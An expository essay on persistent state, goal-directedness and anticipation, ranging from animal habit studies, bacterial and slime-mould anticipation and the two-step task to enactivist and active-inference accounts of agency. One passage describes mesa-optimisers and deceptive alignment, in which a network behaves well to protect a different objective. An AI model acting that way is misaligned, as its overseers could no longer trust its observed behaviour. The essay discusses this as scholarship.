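A simple model shows how the two groups could differ. Suppose a moderately trained rat's tendency to press is the chance that pressing brings a pellet multiplied by the pellet's present value. If the chance is 0.8 and the value is 1, the tendency is 0.8. Illness reduces the value to 0.1, so the tendency drops to 0.08 even though the rat has learned nothing new about the lever. In an overtrained rat, past rewards have linked the sight of the lever directly to pressing, with a strength of 0.8. Illness makes the pellets just as unpleasant for this rat,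 but its tendency to press no longer depends on their value, so it stays at 0.8.

That strength is persistent internal state, because a trained rat and an untrained rat will respond differently to the same lever. But it doesn't specify food as a target, just as the expert's rule about checking the plug doesn't specify a working appliance. Cached values don't specify food either if they consist only of a score for pressing, with no record of which food produced it. The overtrained rat may still represent the food somewhere in its brain, which is presumably why it would refuse the pellets if offered them, but no representation of the food controls its pressing.

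Overtraining doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) found that responding remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Habits also seem to form more readily when food becomes available at random intervals, so that faster pressing earns little extra, than when it arrives after a random number of presses. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) found that choice matters too. They taught young children actions that played video clips, then showed them one of the clips until they tired of it. Children who had trained with a choice of two actions switched to the action that played the other clip, while children who had trained with one action at a time used both equally. Dickinson's explanation is that people who respond at a constant rate rarely see what happens when they don't respond, and so lose track of the link between the action and its outcome.

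The effect of overtraining has been hard to reproduce in human adults. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) described five failed attempts to induce habits by extended practice, including two attempts to replicate Tricomi's result. Pool and colleagues (2022) tried again in four laboratories and found no overall effect of training. Their exploratory analysis suggested that participants with little stress became more habitual with practice, while those with more stress behaved habitually from early on.

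Hardwick and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that a habit can prepare a response without triggering it. Their participants practised pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then learned new keys for some of them. They pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond very quickly. If this is right, de Wit's participants may have acquired habits that their goals usually overrode. A person can then use both habits and goals to control the same action, as many people also seem to do in the two-step task, a laboratory game of linked choices.

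### Searching and steering

Some definitions of optimisation require an explicit goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that scores the positions it might reach is an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so. An autopilot that stores a bearing but compares no alternatives isn't one either, because the definition requires search as well as an explicit goal.

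A training program is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well on its objective. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly interested in the network it produces, which might or might not be an optimiser too. If it is, they call it a mesa-optimiser, and its objective could differ from the one used in training. Their account of deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well in order to protect a different objective, begins with this case. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) relates mesa-optimisation to goal misgeneralisation, but a goal can misgeneralise in a network that isn't a mesa-optimiser. The maze network earned 10 points in training for reaching the cheese and later often went to the top-right corner instead, but Mini and colleagues didn't show that it searches through possible routes. A network could learn a preference for that corner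 without representing an objective that it uses to score routes.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two kinds of optimisation in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try many candidates, evaluate each and keep the best, as a breeder does when comparing a hundred tomato plants. A control process steers a single course of events and can't go back to try something else, as when a cyclist keeps a bicycle upright. The chess program does both. It selects each move by trying alternatives on an internal board, but it can't take back a move it has played.

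Selection needs some way to favour better candidates over worse ones, and in software this is usually an explicit score, though natural selection works without one. Control needs no score, as Balkenius's vehicle shows. In machine learning, the training program selects and the trained network often just controls, so an objective can be explicit in the program and absent from the network. This is a good reason not to assume that Hubinger's definition covers everything that steers towards an outcome. A controller that never searches can still be very effective at reaching the same place from many starting points.

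### Measuring goal-directedness from outside

Several recent measures are designed to estimate how goal-directed a system is from its behaviour alone. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance. Its method assumes a goal, predicts how an agent pursuing that goal with some degree of error would act, and measures how much better this predicts the system's actions than assigning every action the same probability.

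Take the turn at the end of a T-maze. Guessing gives each turn a probability of 0.5. If an agent turns towards the reward 90% of the time, the best prediction based on the goal of reaching the reward gives the correct turn a probability of 0.9. The average improvement, in bits, is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53.

An agent that always turns correctly scores 1 bit, and one that turns at random scores 0. The table with one stored bit solves the maze without a target or a prediction, and it scores 1 bit. So does an agent that stores the location of the reward, predicts where each turn leads and picks the better one. The measure shows how well a goal explains what a system does, but it can't distinguish these two agents.

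Behaviour also usually fits more than one goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat a goal as an event that a system acts to make as likely as possible, given the beliefs attributed to it about its environment. They prove that every system acts optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs. Some of these combinations are trivial. For example, if the event will happen whatever the system does, then everything it does is optimal. MacDermott's measure gives such a goal a score of 0, because it doesn't help predict the system's actions. But other combinations can still fit the same behaviour. An agent that walks into the north arm of a maze might want the food there and know where it is, or it might want to avoid the food and believe that the food is in the south arm.

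Poor performance is also ambiguous, since an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore assess a language model's relevant abilities separately and measure how fully it uses them on a task. They found that goal-directedness in this sense differs from performance and is fairly consistent across tasks.

In some of the grids in the study of GPT-OSS-20B, the model had to collect a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Looking inside the model can help here, because its behaviour doesn't show whether it had a second goal or was just distracted.

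In the ordinary grids, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that an average of 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on its decoded map. A purely behavioural measure would count these moves as evidence that the model was not pursuing the goal, but the model may only have been wrong about where things were. The decoded maps are rough, though. Of all the model's moves, about 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on its decoded map.

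## When does a state that bears on the future count as anticipation?

Automata theory seems to offer an argument that every persistent state is anticipatory. Two copies of a machine with different histories are in the same state if they would produce the same outputs whatever inputs come next. The push-button lamp, for example, is in the same state after three presses as after one. Because this definition compares only how the copies would behave in the future, one could conclude that state is anticipatory by definition, even in the lamp.

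But "whatever inputs come next" covers every possible sequence of inputs. The definition describes the lamp's dispositions, meaning what it would do if someone pressed and what it would do if nobody did. A wine glass is also disposed to shatter if it falls on a stone floor, but it doesn't predict a fall. The theorist compares the possible futures, while the lamp only stores a bit. The argument shows that a system's state settles how it would respond to events, but not that the system has any information about which events are coming.

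### Causal states

Another definition of state does involve what is likely to happen. *Computational Mechanics* groups the possible histories of a process into causal states, placing two histories in the same state if and only if they give the same probabilities for everything that might follow. As *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) points out, no later observation can then help reveal which of the two histories took place.

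A person beside the lamp could press the button only in pairs, on two steps in a row, and toss a coin at each step between pairs to decide whether to begin another. These presses would form a process with two causal states. The chance of a press on the next step is one half after an even number of presses, but a press is certain after an odd number because the person is halfway through a pair. The lamp is dark after an even number and lit after an odd number, so its single bit holds all the information that past presses provide about the next one.

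A longer record could be less useful than the lamp. *What Is a Macrostate?* notes that every method of prediction treats some histories as equivalent, for example by looking only at the last few observations. If the person has pressed on each of the last three steps, those observations don't show whether a pair is half finished, but the lamp does.

Nobody had to change the lamp to give it this information. If the person decided whether to press by tossing a coin at every step, the same bit would not help predict the next press. The correlation depends on the person's habits as much as on the lamp's wiring, and the lamp makes no use of it. Causal states specify what an ideal predictor would have to remember, but not whether a particular system stores or uses that information.

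The theory also extends to systems with inputs. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes the ε-transducer, the smallest model that predicts one process from another as well as possible. The ε-transducer is closer to the automata definition because it describes how outputs depend on inputs without requiring probabilities for the inputs.

### From correlation to planning

Most people who use the word "anticipation" mean more than a correlation with the future, since even the lamp's state has that whenever the right person stands next to it. They differ on how much more they require. The table orders six mechanisms from a bare correlation to planning.

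| Mechanism | What the system holds or computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated state | a trace of something that usually comes before the event | gut bacteria that meet lactose |
| Timed response | an inner cycle that keeps pace with an outer one | a circadian clock |
| Cached value | a score for each action, learned from past results | a driver's habit of turning left |
| Successor representation | how often the agent can expect to visit each place | a walker on a familiar path |
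| Forward model | a predicted result for any action put to it | a flight simulator |
| Planning | a choice that depends on those predicted results | a satellite navigator |

The bacterium *E. coli* shows how a correlated state can be useful. In the gut it encounters lactose before maltose, by about three hours according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, reported that lactose switches on genes the cell will need for maltose, while maltose switches on only its own. Exposure to lactose also made the cells fitter when maltose arrived. *Biological Prescience* explains that the cell saves time because the enzymes for maltose are ready when the maltose appears, but adds that Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure the response time directly.

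Inside the cell, this is a reflex. Lactose causes the cell to make enzymes for maltose, and the enzymes remain. No part of the cell represents the order of the two sugars or the three-hour gap between them. That information came from natural selection, which favoured cells with this reflex because maltose usually followed lactose.

Mitchell and colleagues also exposed bacteria repeatedly to the first sugar, lactose, alone, and these strains lost the response. Weizmann USA's *Exploring the Physical World* reports that this took several months and compares it with Pavlov's dogs, which gradually stopped salivating at a bell once no food followed. But each dog changed its own response, whereas the bacterial population changed because mutants without the response took over. A bacterium given only lactose cannot detect that its maltose enzymes are useless.

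E. coli has not evolved to anticipate every regularity in the gut. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, predicted how the bacterium would respond to seven nutrients if it anticipated their order, and 67% of the predictions matched the measured responses. This is modest support, since some matches would occur by chance. Galactose was a clear exception. It is also plentiful early in the gut, but it turned the maltose genes down. Mutants that the researchers produced to turn those genes up in response to galactose were 12% to 20% less fit than the parent strain, even when maltose arrived an hour after galactose. The researchers concluded that preparing for maltose does more harm than good in this case. However, the mutants came from random changes across the whole genome, so other damage may account for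 part of the difference.

### Keeping time

Unlike a correlated state, a clock can work without an early sign to set it off. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes cyanobacteria that photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night, because the oxygen released by photosynthesis disables the nitrogen-fixing enzyme. The cells start preparing the enzyme just before dark. In one well-studied species, a group of three genes runs the daily cycle, probably through changes in the chemical condition of one protein. This condition is persistent internal state that changes by itself. When it reaches a certain point in its cycle, genes switch on, whether or not the sun is about to set.

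An evolved clock has a fixed period, but some organisms can apparently pick up a new one. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) studied the slime mould *Physarum*, a single huge cell that crawls about a centimetre an hour. They let slime moulds crawl along narrow lanes at 26°C and 90% humidity, then exposed them to three ten-minute spells of colder, drier air (23°C and 60%) at regular intervals. The slime moulds slowed down each time. After the third spell, the researchers kept the air warm and damp, but many of the slime moulds still slowed down when a fourth spell would have begun.

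In 121 trials with spells an hour apart, 30% of the slime moulds slowed down for one missing spell, 20% for two, 10% for three and 40% for none. The team tried seven intervals in all, from 30 to 90 minutes, and some slime moulds slowed down on schedule at each one. A cell that was merely tired, or that always slowed down an hour after a shock, wouldn't have kept to seven different schedules.

After the slime moulds had stopped slowing down, a single cold, dry spell made between 33% and 63% of them slow down again an hour later, depending on when the spell came. A single spell contains no information about an interval, so the slime moulds must have stored it. But the effect appeared only with hourly spells, not with spells 40 or 80 minutes apart, which left Saigusa and colleagues unsure whether to call it recall.

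Their explanation involves no forecast. Suppose the cell contains many chemical oscillators, which are like hands going round a dial at various speeds, and that the cell slows down when many hands are on the left. A cold spell pushes every hand towards the left. Hands that take an hour to go round are back in the same place for the next hourly spell, so repeated pushes gather them into a bunch, while hands with other periods stay scattered. An hour after the last spell, the bunch reaches the left again and the cell slows down. Hands with slightly different speeds then drift apart, and the slowing disappears. Hands with exactly the same speed stay together in groups, so one more push can line the groups up again. The equations use only the present position of each hand, the present conditions and some noise. Saigusa and colleagues showed that this mechanism would be enough to produce the behaviour,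 but they did not show that the slime mould uses it.

In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a smaller and faster organism. They exposed 21 amoebas to four pulses of blue light, which slows the flow inside the cell, and then left them in the dark. When the fifth pulse was due, the median flow dropped by about 30%. By the time a sixth was due, the group as a whole showed no effect. They also report that 90.5% of the cells slowed by more than 20% when the first missing pulse was due. This is weaker evidence than the drop in the group's median, because about a third of the same cells pass the same test in one of the stretches recorded before any light came on.

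### Stored values and stored visits

Cached values contain information about the future in a different form. Suppose a driver's score for turning left is 0.4, and each trip moves it halfway towards 1 if the trip is good or 0 if it is bad. A good trip raises the score to 0.7. The score works as a forecast of how well turning left will go, and the difference between 1 and 0.4 is the forecast's error. But the score doesn't specify what will happen. A score of 0.7 could stand for a quick road or a pretty one, which is why habits can persist after their reward loses its value.

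The successor representation stores more. For each place, it keeps a row of numbers that records how often the agent can expect to visit every place from there, with later visits counting for less. Suppose a path runs from A to B to C and ends there, and each step into the future multiplies a visit's weight by 0.9. The row for A then contains 1 for A, where the agent is now, 0.9 for B, which is one step away, and 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) for C, which is two steps away.

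| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent can learn these numbers without a model of the path. After each step, it updates the row for the place it just left, moving it closer to the sum of one visit to that place and 0.9 times the row for the place it reached. For A, adding one visit to A to 0.9 times B's row gives 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

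The agent calculates a place's value by multiplying the expected visits to each place by the reward there and adding up the results. If C gives a reward of 10 and the other places give none, A's value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the agent then learns that C's reward has risen to 20, the same calculation immediately gives 16.2 for A, even though the agent hasn't walked from A since the change. An agent with only a cached score for A would still have 8.1, and would need to walk the path again, perhaps several times, before its score reflected the change.

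A shortcut is harder for the successor representation to handle. Suppose C again gives a reward of 10, and a new door leads straight from A to C. C is now one step away, so A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the row for A summarises walks from before the door existed, and still gives 8.1. If the agent were offered 8.5 at A to give up the journey, it would accept and end up worse off. An agent with a forward model could add the door to the model and calculate the 9 at once. An agent with a successor representation can correct its estimate only after it has gone through the door.

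The stored rows thus predict only where the agent will go if it carries on as before. A forward model can predict the outcomes of actions that the agent has never taken in that situation, as long as the model is accurate there.

A system that predicts the consequences of its options is planning only if it uses those predictions to choose. Suppose a car's navigator predicts 50 minutes by the usual road and 30 by another, but the driver takes the usual road out of habit. Driver and navigator together have a forward model and an accurate forecast, but the forecast doesn't influence where the car goes. A natural test for this influence is to change the forecast. If someone made the navigator predict 10 minutes for the usual road, a driver who relies on the forecast might switch to that road, while the habitual driver would take it as before.

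### Anticipation with and without a model

According to *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued in 1985 that a system can anticipate only if it contains a predictive model of itself and its inputs, and uses the model's predictions about a later moment to change what it does now. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had similarly suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it.

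Stepp and Turvey reply that much anticipation needs no such model, and use a baseball fielder as an example. The fielder watches the ball's image rise and runs so as to keep it rising at a constant speed. If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should back up. If it slows down, the ball will fall short. A fielder who keeps correcting this way arrives where the ball comes down. The fielder could in principle estimate the ball's speed and angle and use the laws of mechanics to calculate the landing point, but this simpler method doesn't require it.

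In 2000 the physicist Henning Voss showed that one chaotic system can run ahead of another that drives it. Stepp and Turvey describe an experiment with two lasers whose brightness fluctuates chaotically. The first laser receives its own light back after a delay, and this feedback shapes its fluctuations. The second laser receives the first one's light with almost no delay, so it responds to that light sooner, and its brightness rises and falls before the first laser's does. No light travels from the second laser to the first.

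The delay can also be in the follower. If x is the leader and y the follower, the equations are:

- dx/dt = f(x)
- dy/dt = f(y) + k(x − y(t − τ))

The last term pushes the follower until its value τ seconds ago equals the leader's value now. If τ is 2, the follower's value at noon will match the leader's value two seconds after noon. Both equations use only present and past values. The lead is limited because, at long delays, the follower's present value is too weakly related to its earlier one for the correction to work.

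Stepp and Turvey take their names for these two kinds from Daniel Dubois, who called anticipation "weak" when it comes from a model and "strong" when it comes from the system's own dynamics. The labels are easy to misread, since most people would consider a plan the stronger achievement. "Model-based" and "model-free" are clearer. Clocks, slime moulds and lasers would all be model-free.

One argument for the model-free account is that a theorist who says the fielder has a model of the ball's flight still has to explain how the fielder acquired it and knows when to use it. Stepp and Turvey use Dennett's phrase "loan of intelligence" for assuming such a model without explaining it, and they doubt that anyone knows how to provide the explanation.

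However, the follower in these equations may have a model after all. It obeys the same rule f as the leader, and Craik wanted a model to work in the same way as the thing it models. By that standard, the follower looks like a small-scale model of the leader. Stepp and Turvey note that the two rules needn't match, and show in a simulation that a simple oscillator can run ahead of a chaotic system. But they also report that mismatched settings make the anticipation less reliable, as one would expect if it depended partly on the follower's resemblance to the leader.

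Even if the follower is a model in Craik's sense, it isn't a forward model, because it follows one course of events and can't be used to predict what would happen if it acted differently. This seems the better place to draw the line. Rosen's definition is too narrow for anticipation in general, which requires only that a present change depend on information about what hasn't happened yet. His definition suits the more specific ability to prepare for a future unlike any the system or its ancestors have met, since an hourly rhythm, for example, doesn't help a system deal with an unfamiliar door.

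### Purpose and prediction in 1943

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) already distinguished having a purpose from making a prediction. It classed active behaviour as purposeful if it is directed at some final condition. It then divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the action while it is going on, and divided behaviour with feedback by whether it is predictive. A torpedo that turns towards a ship's present position has a purpose and uses feedback but needn't predict. A cat chasing a mouse does predict, because it runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

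The classification grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device that would predict from an aircraft's track where it would be when a shell arrived. An anti-aircraft gun needs this prediction because the shell takes time to arrive and can't be steered in flight. A torpedo that keeps correcting its course may hit a moving ship without any forecast, much as the fielder catches the ball.

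The scheme treats prediction as a subdivision of purposeful behaviour, so it allows purpose without prediction but has no place for something like a flight calculator, which predicts but has no aim. It also classifies things by what they do and largely ignores their mechanism, so anything that heads for the mouse's future position counts as predictive.

Rosenblueth and colleagues used the amoeba as an example of an animal that pursues something without predicting, because they saw no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. The experiments with missing light pulses show that "non-predictive" was too simple a label for the animal, but they don't refute the point about extrapolation, because preparing for a regular event is different from extrapolating a path.

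### A task designed to reveal planning

If several mechanisms can prepare a system for the future, its behaviour may not show which one it is using. Psychologists have tried to address this problem with the two-step task. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave the task to 17 people for about 200 rounds each.

The first choice is between two options, left and right. Left leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers another two options, whose chances of paying out money drift slowly over the session. If someone chooses left, gets the less likely blue screen, and wins, a person who relies on cached values will tend to choose left again, because left was followed by a win. A planner will tend to switch to right, because blue now looks better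 and right usually leads there. For example, if the planner estimates that the red screen is worth 0.4 and the blue one 0.6, they value left at 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and right at 0.54.

The participants used both strategies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as cached values would predict, but the effect also depended on whether they had reached the screen by the common or the rare route, as planning would predict. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for cached values and 39% for planning.

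Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, asked whether an agent could produce the planner's pattern without planning. They first showed that the task gives little reason to plan. In their simulations, the best cached-value agent won 55.8% of rounds and the best planner 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage to planning. Researchers who work with animals want a task in which planning helps, so Akam and colleagues simulated one. In this version, the common route occurred 80% of the time, each screen had a single option, and one screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, swapping every 50 rounds. The planner won 64.9% of rounds and the cached-value agent 59.4%.

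This version also gives simpler agents something to exploit. One of them treats the last result as a cue:

| Last round | Next choice |
|---|---|
| won on red | left |
| lost on red | right |
| won on blue | right |
| lost on blue | left |

An agent that follows this table will switch from left to right after a lucky trip to blue, just as a planner would, but it never considers where right leads. It learns the table by trial and error, caching a value for left and a value for right after each kind of result. Careful analysis can distinguish it from a planner, because its choice depends only on the last round, while a planner's choices also reflect earlier rounds.

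A second agent is much harder to distinguish from the planner. It keeps a belief state, a summary of the past that gives the probability of each hidden situation. The two situations here are "red is the good screen" and "blue is the good screen". If the agent starts at 50% for each, a win on red raises the probability that red is good to 80%, because that win is four times as likely if red is good. The agent then allows for a 1-in-50 chance that the screens have just swapped, which lowers the probability to 78.8%. A second win on red raises it to about 94%. The agent usually goes left if red is more likely to be good and right if blue is. Its belief reflects many earlier rounds, so its choices looked very similar to the planner's in every regression analysis that Akam and colleagues ran, and it won about as often.

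This agent has a rich persistent state but no forward model, so it doesn't predict where its actions will lead. It infers which situation it is in and looks up a response. Akam and colleagues grant that its belief state is a kind of world model, and suggest that model-based and model-free agents may lie on a spectrum. They still consider it worth asking whether an agent predicts the results of a chosen action.

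Akam and colleagues doubt that habits of this kind explain most of the human results in the original study, because Daw's participants had only about 200 rounds and people in such studies usually learn the structure of the task in advance, which encourages them to plan. Animals train for much longer and have more opportunity to learn the pattern. In simulations, fitting models to choices did distinguish the planner from its imitator, but with ten sessions of 10,000 rounds for each agent. Researchers still use the pattern of common and rare routes as a sign of planning, as in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025).

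Imitation is harder in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, where the routes also reverse from time to time, so that left begins to lead mostly to blue. A win on red then no longer shows which way to go next, and the simple table fails. A planner only has to relearn where each option leads. An agent without a forward model could still cope if it distinguished four hidden situations instead of two, one for each combination of the better screen and the current routes, and learned a response to each.

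## Why do some theories of agency and life ask for more than state?

The agent that imitated a planner in the two-step task kept a belief and looked up a response. Switching it off halfway through would have disrupted the experiment, but it's hard to see how it would have harmed the agent. A bacterium, by contrast, may starve if it stops swimming towards food. Many biologists and philosophers think this difference separates real agents from devices that merely store information, and they have tried to work out what an agent needs besides stored information.

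### A diver, a kitten and a bacterium

Enactivists hold that agency and cognition grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves in existence. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions for being an agent:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so no observer has to draw the boundary.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system, rather than its surroundings, adjusts how the two interact.
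- **Normativity:** the system makes these adjustments according to a norm of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and produces the movement, but the tremor doesn't follow any norm of theirs. A kitten whose mother warms it benefits from the warmth, but the mother controls the interaction. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions because it is an individual, produces the movement, and follows a norm of its own.

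State alone can't supply the asymmetry. If S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment, two equations describe how they change:

- dS/dt = F(S, E)
- dE/dt = G(S, E)

The agent and its environment each have a state, and each state affects the other. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add a third equation, Δp = H(S), in which the agent's state changes p, a condition of their interaction. For example, a person who dives into the sea uses their own muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, while a person who falls off a cliff does not, even though the two look much the same on the way down.

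Having state also doesn't give a system a norm, which is a standard it can fail to meet. A latch stores a bit, but neither 0 nor 1 is better for the latch. A cell can fail to repair its membrane and die, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a system like the cell as a network of processes that each depend on at least one other and enable at least one other, and that would run down in isolation. Because the network has to keep rebuilding itself, some conditions are good for it and others are bad, regardless of whether anyone observes it.

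This does not require agents to have explicit goals, and an explicit goal can even count against a system. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's current state and organisation, acts on the agent like an outside constraint. An autopilot's stored bearing seems to fit that description. The bacterium's norm is implicit in how its whole metabolism sustains itself.

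Their definition makes agency depend on state, since a system can regulate itself only if there is some delay between a disturbance and the response. It doesn't make state depend on agency or limit agency to living things, although they consider life sufficient for agency. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still describes agents as systems in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

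### Acting before it happens

López-Díaz and Gershenson think that definitions based on adaptive self-maintenance count too many systems as agents. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that keep it going, and goal-directed if it also tends towards conditions in which it can survive. It is an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings "in light of what has not yet occurred". A cell that repairs damage is goal-directed on this account, and it might be an agent if it also prepares for damage.

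Their theory explicitly allows for state without any of this. They describe a class of chemical systems in which earlier products constrain later reactions, giving the systems a kind of memory without autonomy.

The future-directed condition is also weaker than it sounds. López-Díaz and Gershenson say anticipation doesn't require a separately installed predictor. Present processes and traces of the past can be enough if they bias what the system does next in ways that help it survive. This is anticipation in the model-free sense, although elsewhere they say an agent selects among possible interactions in light of their consequences, which sounds closer to planning. A satellite navigator plans but wouldn't qualify, because engineers chose its sensors, its variables and its standard of success.

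One proposed test has two parts. Researchers first check whether an internal variable improves predictions of the system's future survival. For example, if their average error is 0.5 when they use only present conditions and reactions, and 0.3 when they add the variable, the predictive gain is 0.2. They then disrupt the variable and check whether this impairs the system's survival-promoting actions more than an equally damaging disturbance elsewhere would. A variable that passes only the first part may merely correlate with future survival, and one that passes only the second may belong to ordinary feedback.

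López-Díaz and Gershenson haven't yet run this test on the systems they discuss, but they expect a weak result for some recently developed polymer vesicles. These tiny synthetic compartments can grow, reproduce and even pass on variations, but López-Díaz and Gershenson see no sign that the vesicles prepare for anything.

### Reacting, predicting and intending

Active inference is a theory that treats perception and action as ways of keeping a system's sensations in line with its predictions. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, use it to distinguish three grades of behaviour. In reactive behaviour, the system doesn't anticipate the consequences of its actions. In "sentient" behaviour, a technical term that doesn't imply feeling, the system acts on predictions of what it would sense after a given action. Intentional behaviour also aims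 at a particular end state. They suggest that thermostats are reactive, insects may be sentient and mammals may be intentional.

Their main example comes from a 2022 experiment in which neurons in a dish controlled the paddle in a simple version of the video game Pong. Nobody knows how to reward a dish of neurons, so the experimenters delivered unpredictable noise whenever the paddle missed the ball. Friston and colleagues simulated an agent in a similar game. It scores each action by adding two quantities:

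- risk, which is how far the sensations it predicts differ from those it prefers
- ambiguity, which is how uncertain its sensations would be even if it knew what state the world was in

The simulated game has 30 sensory channels, each on or off, and a miss fills them all with random input. If each channel is then independently on or off with equal probability, a miss has an ambiguity of 30 bits, compared with 0 for a hit with fully predictable results. The agent learns which states lead to noise and avoids them, so it begins to return the ball without ever receiving a reward.

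The agent managed rallies of up to seven hits on a court 5 units wide and 6 high. Its rallies never exceeded four hits on a court 8 wide and 4 high, because it didn't look far enough ahead to move the paddle in time. The researchers then gave it intended end states in which the paddle hits the ball. After about three minutes of simulated play, it could play the harder game fluently.

The difference was clearer in a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves balls between three towers to reach a target arrangement. An agent without an intended end state preferred arrangements that looked more like the target, and it failed on every problem that needed five or more moves. The other agent worked backwards from the target, finding every arrangement one move away, then two moves away, and so on until it reached the current one. It could then rule out any move that didn't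 bring it closer to the target. It solved all 100 problems, although both agents evaluated only one move ahead.

This second agent's target meets the test for an explicit goal, but Friston and colleagues don't require such goals for an agent to have state. Their examples of reactive behaviour include Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of cached values and takes the action with the highest value. An agent that updates this table as it acts carries a great deal of state from one step to the next, yet they class it as reactive, like the thermostat. They argue that even a baby doesn't meet their standard for intention, because it lacks a precise model of the hidden states of its world.

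They also claim that reinforcement learning can't explain sentient or intentional behaviour. The simulations support this less well, because they compare active-inference agents with one another. As the paper acknowledges, programs trained by reinforcement learning had mastered games like Pong years earlier.

### Does everything that lasts predict?

The free energy principle, on which active inference rests, is a broader claim about systems with a boundary called a Markov blanket, through which all influences between inside and outside must pass. Once we know the state of the boundary, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. Friston and colleagues hold that the inner states of such a system will "look as if they track" what is outside.

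A jar of honey roughly illustrates why some theories of agency and life require more than state. The honey and the kitchen exchange heat only through the glass. If the glass is warm, the honey and the kitchen probably are too, so an observer can treat the honey's temperature as an estimate of the kitchen's.

The principle then describes the system as keeping its surprise low, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of what it senses. A condition that a system is in 99% of the time has a surprise of about 0.01 bits, and one it is in 1% of the time has about 6.6 bits. Anything that lasts spends most of its time in conditions usual for it, so its average surprise tends to be low. Free energy equals surprise plus the error in the system's implied best guess about its surroundings, and this error can't be negative. Reducing free energy improves the guess or lowers the surprise,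 so a theorist can describe the system as predicting its surroundings.

One objection is that this counts too many systems as predictive. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit similar statistical descriptions. They add that a Markov blanket exists only relative to a model somebody has chosen, whereas a cell builds and repairs its membrane. The statistics can't explain why the membrane is there or why losing it would matter to the cell.

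Perhaps everything that lasts predicts, if "predicting" is defined broadly enough to cover the honey, but that wouldn't mean the honey has a forward model. Lasting isn't enough for prediction in the stricter sense that requires one. The phrase "look as if" partly allows for this distinction, as do the three grades of behaviour, since a thermostat can fit the general description without predicting the consequences of its actions.

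The argument also concerns the survival of a whole system rather than of a variable inside it. A disposable camera has such a variable, the number of pictures left, so the same press of the button takes a picture 27 times and then does nothing. Taking those pictures uses up the camera. A glass marble may last for centuries without such a variable, responding to every tap in the same way.

### What different fields require

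People who build AI agents have a more practical reason to ask for more than state, because they need to know which products the word "agent" covers. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. The second requirement excludes purely reactive systems, and the third excludes stateless ones. The chess program that clears its memory after every move would meet the second requirement but not the third.

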